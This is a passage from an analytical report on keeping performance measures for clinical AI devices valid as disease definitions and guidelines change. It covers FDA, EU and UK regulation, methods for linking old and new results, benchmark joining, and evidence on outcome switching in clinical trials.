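The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and healthcare infrastructure as possible causes of drift, and says that changes to clinical guidelines may affect how a system behaves. The agency asked which metrics people use, how they define and weight them, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance gets worse. It did not ask when or how to revise a metric in any of its 15 questions, though respondents could raise the subject under a general question about other considerations. The FDA's wording treats a fall in performance as something that happens to the device.

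In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots that give medical advice. It would test a finished device on benchmarks before launch, confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions, and then monitor the device in use. The law firm WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring:

- *Repeat benchmarking.* The maker retests the device against thresholds set in advance, on a schedule and after events such as a change to the underlying model.
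- *Clinician review.* Independent clinicians assess samples of real inputs and outputs against criteria set in advance.
- *Drift monitoring.* The maker looks for declines linked to changes in patients, data or parts of the model, again using thresholds set in advance.

Clinicians reviewing real cases are the most likely to notice that medicine has changed, but only if they are allowed to depart from the original criteria. WSGR's examples of events that would trigger a retest are technical and do not include a new guideline or disease definition.

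The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before launch if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly for this, on the grounds that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies get devices authorised, and it openly welcomes the savings for its clients.

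The drawback is that patients would use a less-tested device, with monitoring as their main protection. An outdated measure would then do more harm, because there would be less other evidence to check it against. So far, few makers have planned any surveillance after launch.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will make this trade, because the agency has been reluctant to use it even though earlier guidance already allowed it for other devices. Lenz also objects that the paper doesn't explain how makers should work out the design requirements that acceptance criteria depend on. This gap also makes revision harder, because a maker can't easily tell whether a threshold is outdated if nobody recorded why it was chosen.

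None of this is policy. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invited comments until 19 October 2026 and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legislation. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA first published a discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance documents followed years later.

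### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Retesting a device against its launch threshold shows whether it can still do what it did at launch. Besides the usual ways benchmarks age, a threshold can go stale when the correct answers change.

Suppose a device must answer 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly and scores 93% at launch. A new guideline then changes the correct answer to 60 of the questions. The device had answered about 56 of those correctly. If the maker updates it to follow the guideline equally well, the results are:

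| | Original answer key | Revised answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Device left as it was | 93.0% (pass) | 87.4% (fail) |
| Updated device | 87.4% (fail) | 93.0% (pass) |

With the original key, the maker would have to withhold the better version and could keep selling the worse one.

The FDA's proposals could allow a revised answer key. According to Innolitics, the agency wants benchmarks to test devices on current guidelines, and makers to retest modified devices on "the same capabilities". A maker could keep testing the same capability against the 90% threshold but replace the questions whose answers have changed. Someone would still have to decide when a guideline is settled enough to change the key.

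A comparator can also become outdated. When there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician in practice. If typical clinicians scored 80% at launch and now score 88%, a device that scores 85% beats the launch figure but does worse than the clinicians it advises. The agency also asks, as WSGR notes, whether makers should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it. Someone would have to measure that care again to keep the comparison current.

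### A new project with hospitals

The FDA has contracted ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on medical device safety, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026, and Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or list of participants. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI.

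The project aims to follow devices over time where clinicians use them, so it will have to deal with outcome definitions. If each participating hospital used its own definition of sepsis, the resulting differences in AUROC could look like differences in how well the device works.

ECRI recommends that organisations define the outcome they expect from an AI tool and monitor it after launch. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who can take a device offline. They could decide at the same time who may revise its outcome definition.

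### The European Union's moving comparator

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires makers to plan how they will monitor devices after sale. Under Annex III, the plan must include "suitable indicators and threshold values" for continually reassessing a device's benefits and risks. The maker chooses the threshold values, and for all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent certifier called a notified body checks the maker's work.

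The regulation also requires makers to judge risks and benefits in light of the generally acknowledged "state of the art", which means what medicine currently accepts as good practice, not necessarily the most advanced technology. The standard of comparison is therefore supposed to change as accepted practice changes. Suppose a sepsis alert has caught 60% of cases since launch, while the usual alternatives have improved from 50% to 75%. The alert still meets a launch threshold of 60%, but the maker should have to explain why the alert's benefits still justify its risks.

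This approach guards against an outdated baseline better than a fixed number does, but it is less precise because nobody announces when a new definition becomes the state of the art. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, yet in April 2026 Medicare proposed a penalty based on the older criteria. A maker could defend either definition, and might prefer the one that makes its product look better.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put them on the market, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 15 requires them to state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which metrics were used. A new disease definition could make the stated accuracy out of date even if the system hasn't changed.

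The monitoring plan is meant to follow a template, but the template has been delayed. The original Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, required the European Commission to set out a template in binding rules by 2 February 2026. Amendments made in 2026 replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Makers of products that already need a monitoring plan under certain other EU laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, can add the new elements to that plan instead of writing a second one. Article 72 has no procedure for revising a metric, so the template would be an obvious place to ask for one.

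Article 43 of the AI Act has a counterpart to the US PCCP, and it too covers only changes that the provider foresaw. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that its provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

### The United Kingdom

New rules on post-market surveillance of medical devices took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, review the data they collect, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The rules cover medical devices in general and have no procedure for AI systems whose outcome definition has changed. Incident reports are also unlikely to reveal a stale measure, because a new definition can halve an alert's positive predictive value without harming anyone.

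In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). People with concerns may have been more likely to respond. A summary from Patient Safety Learning reports the view that rules designed for static devices are poorly suited to adaptive AI.

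The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under one of them, the MHRA would first authorise a new model for use under close supervision, then grant fuller authorisation once the model had been shown to be safe and to work well. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, public access to safety information, and stronger enforcement powers. The government has promised a response but has not said when.

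Staged authorisation would make the choice of measure more important. If experts redefined sepsis during the supervised period, a sepsis alert could miss its target for full authorisation even though it worked as well as before. The MHRA hosted the working group behind Rotalinti and colleagues' advice on drift, but the advice is not binding.

### A new definition of sepsis under each set of rules

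Suppose a company sells the same sepsis alert, authorised as a medical device, in all three places. Its monitoring plan sets a minimum PPV of 25%. Hospitals adopt a new definition of sepsis, and the PPV falls from 29% to 20% although the model has not changed.

| | If the maker retrains the model on the new labels | If the maker keeps the model and revises the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Must apply again, unless its PCCP already covers the new definition | Must generally apply again if the threshold is part of a PCCP |
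| European Union | May need a notified body's approval, depending on the change | Must justify the new threshold in its surveillance plan |
| Great Britain | May need approval from the British equivalent of a notified body | Must justify the new threshold in its surveillance plan |

The US rules could perversely let a maker release an update based on the outdated definition sooner than one based on the current definition. The FDA allows a plan to list drift as a trigger for retraining, so the fall in PPV might start the process automatically. The maker could then retrain on the old labels without a new application, but would need one to use the new labels.

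A European maker has more freedom to conclude that the threshold is wrong and the model is sound, which could also help it explain away a real failure. Double scoring would give the best evidence of whether the threshold or the model is at fault, but none of these rules specifically requires it.

The maker may not know that the definition has changed. Hospitals produce most of the labels, and they can adopt a new definition without altering the device or telling the maker. Article 72 allows for providers to get performance data from the organisations that use their systems. If those organisations don't record which definition they applied, and from what date, the maker could combine labels from both definitions and mistake a series of separate switches for a gradual decline in performance.

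## How can results before and after a revision be compared?

When a hospital changes its definition of sepsis, its old and new figures are no longer comparable. The most reliable remedy is to apply one definition to both periods. If the records don't allow that, the hospital has to estimate how much the change shifted the figures, either from a set of cases judged under both definitions or from the trend in the figures.

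### Recomputing past results

Nova Scotia changed its definition of a confirmed case of Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, on 1 January 2023. The old definition required both a positive laboratory result and clinical evidence of the illness, while the new one requires only the laboratory result. Nsitem, Cram and colleagues applied the new definition to stored laboratory results from 2018 to 2022 (*Changing case definition*, 2026), which raised the number of confirmed cases for those years from 1,745 to 4,238.

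The new definition also changed the trend, from rates that rose and fell with no clear direction to a clear increase. Under the old definition, the province's Western Zone, where the disease first became established, had 15% or less of the cases in 2021 and 2022. Under the new one, it had most of the cases every year.

Multiplying the old counts by a single factor would have missed this, because the gap between the two counts grew. Nsitem and colleagues put the gap at 18% in 2019 and 129% in 2022. They probably divided each difference by the average of the two counts, because simple increases of that size could not produce the 143% rise in the total. If so, the new count was about 1.2 times the old one in 2019 and about 4.6 times in 2022. The likely reason is that public health staff had less time to follow up positive tests during the pandemic and never fully caught up, so the old count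 depended partly on their workload.

Recomputation assumes that the stored records mean the same thing throughout. In April 2021 the province adopted a test that is about 25% more sensitive for early Lyme disease, and doctors were also ordering more tests. When the researchers reduced the later counts to allow for the new test, cases still rose, but by less. The new definition can also count people whose antibodies come from an infection years earlier.

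Nova Scotia's old records were sufficient to recompute earlier results under the new definition, which needs less information than the old one. Nobody can reliably extend the old series past 2022, however, because a confirmed case no longer requires clinical evidence. A hospital planning a revision should therefore find out which data the old definition uses before staff stop collecting them.

### Overlap periods and linking factors

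If a hospital can't recompute its past results, it can double-score new cases for a while, much as the CDC kept infection reports on two baselines. The overlap gives a linking factor:

Linking factor = cases under the new definition ÷ cases under the old definition

Both counts must come from the same records. The hospital then multiplies its older totals by the factor to estimate what the new definition would have found.

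For example, Dutta and colleagues labelled the Massachusetts encounters under three definitions and found 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases and 3,881 Adult Sepsis Events. The factor for a switch from Sepsis-3 to Adult Sepsis Events is therefore 3,881 ÷ 5,832, or 0.67. A hospital with 300 Sepsis-3 cases in an earlier year would convert them to about 200 Adult Sepsis Events.

This assumes that the earlier patients resembled those in the overlap. The factor varies widely within the same health system:

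| Patients | Sepsis-3 cases | Adult Sepsis Events | Factor | 300 old cases become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,832 | 3,881 | 0.67 | 200 |
| Academic hospitals | 3,354 | 2,427 | 0.72 | 217 |
| Community hospitals | 2,376 | 1,423 | 0.60 | 180 |
| Critical access hospitals (small and rural) | 102 | 31 | 0.30 | 91 |
| Admitted after a planned operation | 210 | 199 | 0.95 | 284 |
| Sent home from the emergency department | 374 | 6 | 0.02 | 5 |

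Patients who went home from the emergency department almost never met the definition of an Adult Sepsis Event, because it requires sustained antibiotic treatment. Critical access hospitals may have a low factor for a similar reason, if they transfer their sickest patients before treatment has lasted long enough.

The conversion factor therefore becomes inaccurate when the mix of hospitals changes. Suppose that three-quarters of the 300 old cases came from community hospitals and the rest from academic ones. The right factor would be 0.63, which gives 189 cases instead of 200. If the true number of cases then stayed the same, a monitoring team that used 0.67 would wrongly report a fall of about 5%. The error would be much larger for a critical access hospital, where a factor of 0.67 would give more than twice as many expected cases as the right factor.

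Using a separate factor for each kind of hospital reduces this error but makes each factor less precise. The factor of 0.30 for critical access hospitals is based on only 102 old cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.45.

The same consideration determines how long an overlap should last. In the earlier example of 1,000 sepsis alerts, 290 were correct under the old definition and 200 under the new one, including 190 that were correct under both. The factor for those alerts is 0.69. Its relative standard error is roughly the square root of the number of alerts that changed category, divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

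√(100 + 10) ÷ √(290 × 200) = 0.044

The 95% range is therefore about 0.63 to 0.75. Ten times as many alerts would narrow it to about 0.67 to 0.71. A hospital would also want the overlap to include both winter and summer, because the mix of infections changes with the seasons.

### Double-coded death certificates

The US government has for decades estimated linking factors for causes of death, which it calls comparability ratios. It began to use ICD-10 codes for deaths in 1999, 16 years before hospitals adopted a version for diagnoses. To prepare, the National Center for Health Statistics took death certificates from 1996 that it had already coded under ICD-9 and coded them again under ICD-10. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports preliminary results for 1,852,671 deaths, 80% of all deaths in 1996.

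Among these deaths, influenza and pneumonia was the underlying cause of 72,371 under ICD-9 but 50,526 under ICD-10, a ratio of 0.698. The count fell mainly because a coding rule changed. When a certificate lists pneumonia with another illness, ICD-10 more often treats the pneumonia as a consequence and counts the other illness as the underlying cause.

The published totals for influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 deaths in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, which reduces the drop to 0.7%, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the new rules.

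A revision can move many deaths between categories and still produce a ratio close to 1. The ratio for cancer was 1.007, but many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia, and nearly as many moved out overall, mostly to HIV or to tumours of uncertain behaviour. For a model that predicted cancer deaths, the revision would have turned some correct predictions into errors and some errors into correct predictions.

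Linking factors can also go out of date. ICD-9 classified "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia, but ICD-10 classifies any mention of Alzheimer's as Alzheimer's disease. The comparability ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.55 for the 1996 deaths. Doctors then began to report this kind of dementia more often, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would be at least 1.69 for deaths in 1998 and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. CDC's *Comparability ratio*, updated in September 2026, gives a final ratio of 1.58. An analyst who applied it to 1998 deaths could mistake part of the coding change for a rise in Alzheimer's deaths.

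The linking factor depends on how coders and software apply the new rules, which can change. The first ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.85, because ICD-10 required a certificate to make clear that the vehicle had a motor. US officials then decided that any vehicle accident on a road would count, and the ratio rose to 0.98. A ratio of 0.91 for bacterial sepsis in newborns resulted mainly from software errors. A hospital that estimates a linking factor during a pilot should check it again once the final software is running.

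The sample was also incomplete because the coding software rejected about a fifth of the certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time for the report. The rejected certificates often involved rare causes, deaths in pregnancy or complications of surgery, so the researchers published no ratios for causes that the sample represented poorly. A hospital that double-scores only the cases its software can label would have the same gap.

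Anderson et al. and the CDC both caution against applying a national ratio to particular ages, races or sexes. The ratio can differ between groups because they die of different combinations of illnesses, even though the coding rules are in principle the same for nearly everyone.

### Why a linking factor can't convert accuracy

A linking factor converts a number of cases. It can't convert an alert's PPV or AUROC, because those depend on which patients change category.

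Suppose that a hospital had 300 cases of sepsis under its old definition, and that 200 of them were among the 1,000 patients with an alert. A new definition removes 100 cases and adds none. The linking factor is 0.67 in every row below except the first:

| | Cases with an alert | Cases without an alert | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 200 | 100 | 20% | 67% |
| All the removed cases had an alert | 100 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
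| The removed cases are a typical mix | 133 | 67 | 13% | 67% |
| None of the removed cases had an alert | 200 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

Multiplying the old PPV by 0.67 gives the correct new PPV only if the new definition removes the same proportion of cases from patients with and without an alert. This is unlikely, because a new definition often removes the mildest cases, which an alert is less likely to flag. In Massachusetts, the PPV was 11.4% under Sepsis-3. Multiplying this by 0.67 predicts 7.6% for the Adult Sepsis Event, but the actual figure was 5.9%. The different alert thresholds could explain part of the gap.

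The AUROC and the number of cases can move in opposite directions. In Massachusetts, the AUROC was higher under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, although fewer cases met the SEP-1 definition. To convert any measure of accuracy from one definition to the other, a hospital needs each patient's score and both labels, which means double scoring each case.

Individual records also reveal differences that a total can hide. *The impact on relative risk estimates* examines how a coding change affected such estimates, using 2,296,922 deaths coded under both ICD-9 and ICD-10.

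*The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* gives the share of one revision's deaths that the other revision put in the same category, which ranged from 26% to 100% depending on the cause of death. This mismatch can distort a comparison between two groups if most of the deaths in one group fall under one revision. A hospital would have the same problem if it compared patients from before and after an alert's launch and the outcome's definition had changed in between.

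### Estimating the break from the trend

Sometimes nobody has judged any cases both ways. Analysts can then look for a sudden jump in the figures at the time of the change. Rey, Aouba and colleagues (2011), in *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*, used this method on 13 causes of death in six European countries between 1970 and 2005. For a single jump, their model is:

log(expected deaths) = log(population) + g(t) + d × step(t)

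Here g(t) is a smooth trend over time. The step is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and d is the size of the jump on a logarithmic scale. The equivalent of a linking factor is e to the power d, so a d of −0.40 gives a factor of 0.67.

The model found 49 jumps. The researchers asked the national statistics offices about them, and the offices confirmed 42 of the 44 they gave an answer on. Some of the jumps were unrelated to a new classification. In East Germany, for example, recorded stroke deaths jumped by 45% in 1991, when reunification brought a complete change of coding staff.

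Double coding provided a check on the model for a few causes. For stroke deaths in England and Wales, both methods gave a factor of 1.13, although another table in the paper lists the jump as 1.24. The model missed several smaller breaks that double coding had found, with factors of 1.06 to 1.13, partly because Rey and colleagues set a very strict threshold to avoid false jumps.

A jump can also differ between groups. Of the 47 jumps the researchers examined further, 28 varied significantly by age, sex or both. And the model assumes that the change shifts the level of the series but not its slope. That assumption would fail for the recorded diabetes complications that kept rising faster than expected after the US adopted the new codes in 2015.

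If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis and a new version of its alert in the same month, the step in the results reflects both changes, and removing it would hide any real benefit or harm from the new version.

Research on autism faces a harder form of this problem. Diagnoses have risen for decades, while committees have revised the criteria on known dates and awareness has grown gradually. MacInnis (2021), in *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends*, proposes a model that separates these influences. Each revision gets a criteria factor, which multiplies the share of children who count as having autism from that year on:

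Effective prevalence = original prevalence × the product of all criteria factors so far

Suppose 1% of the children born in a certain year have autism under the original criteria. If one revision has a factor of 1.2 and a later one has a factor of 0.9, the effective prevalence becomes 1.2% after the first revision and 1.08% after the second.

The model can separate the influences because each leaves a different pattern in the ages at diagnosis. A real rise in autism increases diagnoses by the same proportion at every age. Greater awareness leads to earlier diagnoses, which leaves fewer children to diagnose later. New criteria abruptly shift the number of diagnoses in one calendar year, among children of many ages.

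MacInnis tested the model on simulated data and does not estimate the actual factors for autism. The model assumes there are no false diagnoses, and that all undiagnosed children with recognisable symptoms have the same chance of being diagnosed in a given year. In practice, children with severe symptoms tend to be diagnosed sooner. MacInnis also warns that simply adding a yes-or-no variable for the current criteria can make a real trend look smaller than it is.

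### Joining AI benchmarks

When developers replace a benchmark, the questions change as well as the scoring, so there may be no cases to double-score. One solution is to keep some old questions in the new test. Suppose a model scored 80% on the old test and its successor scored 65% on the new one, but both answered 80 of the 100 shared questions correctly. The new test is probably harder, and the successor is probably no worse. This conclusion assumes that the right answers to the shared questions haven't changed and that the successor did not see them in training.

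Tests without shared questions can still be joined through models that have taken both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this for general-purpose models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using this formula:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The values of C, D and α are those that best fit all the scores together.

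Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Someone who replaced the first benchmark with the second would see the score drop by 13 points even though the model had not changed.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. A hospital that switched from a test of medical knowledge to a test of note-writing could not assume that one scale covers both.

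The method also needs enough overlap. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are poor measures of ability. This is a particular problem for new benchmarks, since most models do badly on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

Their method uses each benchmark's average score, not the answers to individual questions, so the result depends partly on how developers group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The joined series is also a weak basis for detecting changes in the pace of progress. When the researchers simulated steady progress, their test wrongly reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

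Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. Because all the scores are fitted together, a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others whose results have not changed. Epoch AI says it may also revisit the two fixed points as new models and benchmarks arrive. Comparisons of index values from different dates should therefore use a single version of the index.

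## When should a measure be kept, replaced or run alongside a new one?

Every method of joining old and new results loses some precision, so a hospital needs a good reason to change a measure. It can keep the old one, replace it, or calculate both for a while. The choice depends on how badly the old measure misleads people and how much history the hospital would lose by dropping it.

### The case for keeping a measure

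Staff need a fixed measure to see a trend. If a sepsis alert caught 80% of cases in its first year and catches 70% now, staff can tell that something has changed only if they counted cases the same way both times.

A new baseline can also hide a slow decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic model. A version passed if its sensitivity and specificity were each at most five points below the reference version's and at least one was higher. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. When the rule compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended well below where they started. Comparing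 each version with all earlier approved versions prevented this.

A hospital that resets its baseline every year is using the first rule. But comparing new versions only with the launch version can also fail. In another simulation, the versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A rule that compared each version only with the launch version performed much like one that approved everything, presumably because even the poor later versions beat the launch version. Feng and colleagues mostly assume that the patients and the data stay the same, so their results support a fixed baseline only while the old measure keeps its meaning.

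The third argument is that whoever picks the new measure can pick a flattering one. The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues tested looks better under SEP-1 when judged by AUROC, but better under Sepsis-3 when judged by PPV or calibration error. In Boston, a vendor could quote the AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay, while a critic could quote 0.53 per prediction, which is barely better than guessing. The AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53 from 0.62 when Tuttle and colleagues silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff.

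*Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* (Kahan and Jairath, 2018) reanalysed a trial of two blood transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. The main clinical outcome was further bleeding, which the paper defined in eight ways. The definitions differed in whether they counted bleeding that had never stopped, whether a doctor had to see the bleeding directly, and whether the count ended at discharge or on day 28. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the policies were equally good, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and five of the eight results were statistically significant.

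### The case for replacing it

A consistent trend isn't much use if it tracks the wrong thing. An outdated baseline, like the one from 2015 for *C. difficile*, can make a hospital look good when it is doing much worse than the national average. The Nebraska hospitals that saved blood culture bottles could have raised their SEP-1 scores by using scarce bottles on patients who didn't need them.

An outdated measure can also lead a hospital to update a model that works, taking on the risks of an update for no benefit. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) added laboratory results to a model that flagged the top 20% of hospital visits. Patients with results moved up the ranking and pushed others down. Among admitted patients without results, the share the model flagged was 72% to 80% lower in every racial group than with a retrained model. For those on Medicaid, the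 US public insurance for people with low incomes, the share fell from 6.3% to 0.7%. The added data caused this loss, so retraining on the same inputs might not cause it. Changing the alert list while leaving the model as it was largely fixed the problem.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor designed to ignore harmless changes in the data. This could prevent some needless retraining, but it wouldn't help when the labels are the problem.

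Sometimes new knowledge shows that the original measure was a poor choice. ACTT-1, a trial of the drug remdesivir in 1,062 patients with COVID-19, began in February 2020 with patients' condition on day 15 as its primary outcome. By early April, evidence from elsewhere suggested that the illness could last longer than doctors had expected. The investigators changed the primary outcome to time to recovery, followed patients to day 29, and kept the original outcome as a key secondary one. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, point out that such a switch works only if the trial is already collecting data on the new outcome. For the same reason, a hospital should store the data it would need to apply likely future definitions of an outcome.

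### What a reset costs

After a reset, a hospital needs time to collect a new baseline and then more time to detect a change from it. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, using a two-sided 5% test. The number of true cases it needs in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At 50 cases a month, the hospital needs about six months for the baseline and another six for the comparison, so it could easily miss a ten-point fall during the first year.

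Relabelling archived cases under the new definition shortens the wait, because the baseline exists from the first day:

| Archived cases relabelled | New cases needed | Time until the hospital can test for a fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290, after 290 for the baseline | 12 months |
| 290 | 290 | 6 months |
| 600 | about 210 | 4 months |
| 1,200 | about 185 | just under 4 months |

Even an unlimited archive would leave a wait of more than three months, because the hospital still needs about 165 new cases.

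Detecting a smaller fall, or any fall at a smaller hospital, takes far longer. A fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 cases, or 22 months, in each period to detect. The two small rural hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. At that rate, one hospital would take more than two and a half years to collect 290 cases. Under the narrower Adult Sepsis Event, it would take more than eight years. A hospital that size would have to pool its results with others that use the same definition.

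### When trials change their outcomes

Clinical trials show what can happen when people are able to change a measure after seeing results. Researchers are supposed to name a trial's primary outcome in a public registry before they start. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the registry entries of 389 trials with the published reports and found that 130 (33.4%) had changed at least one primary outcome. In 66 of these, the report left out a registered outcome or didn't identify it as primary, and in 40 it introduced a new one.

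Trials that changed their outcome reported effects 16% larger on average. If a trial that kept its outcome found an odds ratio of 0.80, a similar trial that changed it would be expected to report about 0.67. But when Chen and colleagues excluded trials with more than two groups, the difference shrank to 4% and could easily have been due to chance.

The timing and direction of changes also raise suspicion. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, among 13,238 completed trials, those that changed their primary outcome after they ended were more likely to report a significant result. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cite a study in which 19 of 23 discrepancies favoured significant results. They also cite a study that judged 110 of 123 trials to have no risk of outcome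 reporting bias in their primary outcomes, but its researchers had started with 600 trials and could find a protocol or registry entry for only those 123.

A change can be well justified and still go unexplained. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials had switched a primary outcome. Some may have had reasons as good as ACTT-1's, but only 16 of the 104 gave a reason.

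None of these studies covers AI monitoring, and the 16% figure doesn't measure how far a hospital might inflate an AUROC. The temptation to switch to a more flattering measure probably exists in monitoring too, and in some ways the conditions are worse. A monitoring team may see its score every month, whereas many trial investigators don't see their results until the end of the trial. The team may also have no public record of the measure it chose at launch. But a hospital can often recalculate the old measure from stored records, so an outsider with access could check whether a change made the results look better.

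### When UK practices lost their incentives

Dropping a measure may also lead people to neglect the work it covered. In 2004 the UK began paying general practices for meeting more than 150 quality indicators under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The payments made up 20% to 25% of practices' income. The National Health Service withdrew many of the indicators in 2014, and Scotland ended all the incentives in 2016.

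Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, compared recorded care after the withdrawals with what earlier trends predicted. These are the median differences in percentage points:

| Kind of indicator | Number | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic foot screening | 7 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
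| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | 7 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | 11 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | 6 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| All | 31 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Introducing incentives had raised recorded quality by a median of 6.1 points after one year but only 0.7 after three.

When Scotland ended its financial incentives for primary care, England kept its remaining ones, so the two countries can be compared directly. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that recorded quality in Scotland fell relative to England on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three. Flu vaccination and drugs to prevent blood clots showed no change.

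Part of the fall was in record-keeping. If a practice didn't record a patient's blood pressure, the scheme counted it as uncontrolled, so the indicator could get worse while patients' blood pressure stayed the same. But *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) also examined laboratory tests, where a fall is harder to explain by record-keeping. The Jersey Evening Post reports falls of 9.2% in thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid and 37.5% in blood-sugar tests for patients with serious mental illness. According to the University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*, the researchers concluded that care itself had changed.

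A drop in testing doesn't always mean worse care. Andrew Green, of the doctors' GP Committee, told Pulse that he had expected some of the drop because practices had been doing some work every year that patients needed less often. The indicators can't show how much of the lost work was useful, which is one reason Ho and colleagues recommend measuring care independently of the data that practices report for payment.

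This evidence is more about removing payments than removing a measure, since Scotland kept collecting the data for three years. If nobody's income depends on an AI system's score, dropping the score should have less effect. It won't change how the software runs, although the nurses who answer its alerts might become less diligent. A more specific danger is that staff stop recording data that a model's labels depend on. If practices examined as many diabetic feet as before but recorded far fewer, many patients would be wrongly labelled as having missed the examination, and a model that predicts who will miss it would seem to overlook them.

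### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A hospital can write down before launch what would make it change the measure. *Reporting standards for guideline-based performance measures* recommends stating such criteria explicitly. *Refining the Quality Indicator Set from the Dutch Audit* describes an obesity surgery audit that considers dropping an indicator if the variance between hospitals stays below 0.001 for two years and no hospital is an outlier. That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Complication rates between 1% and 3% would always meet the variance condition, even though one hospital's rate could be three times another's, so the outlier check is essential.

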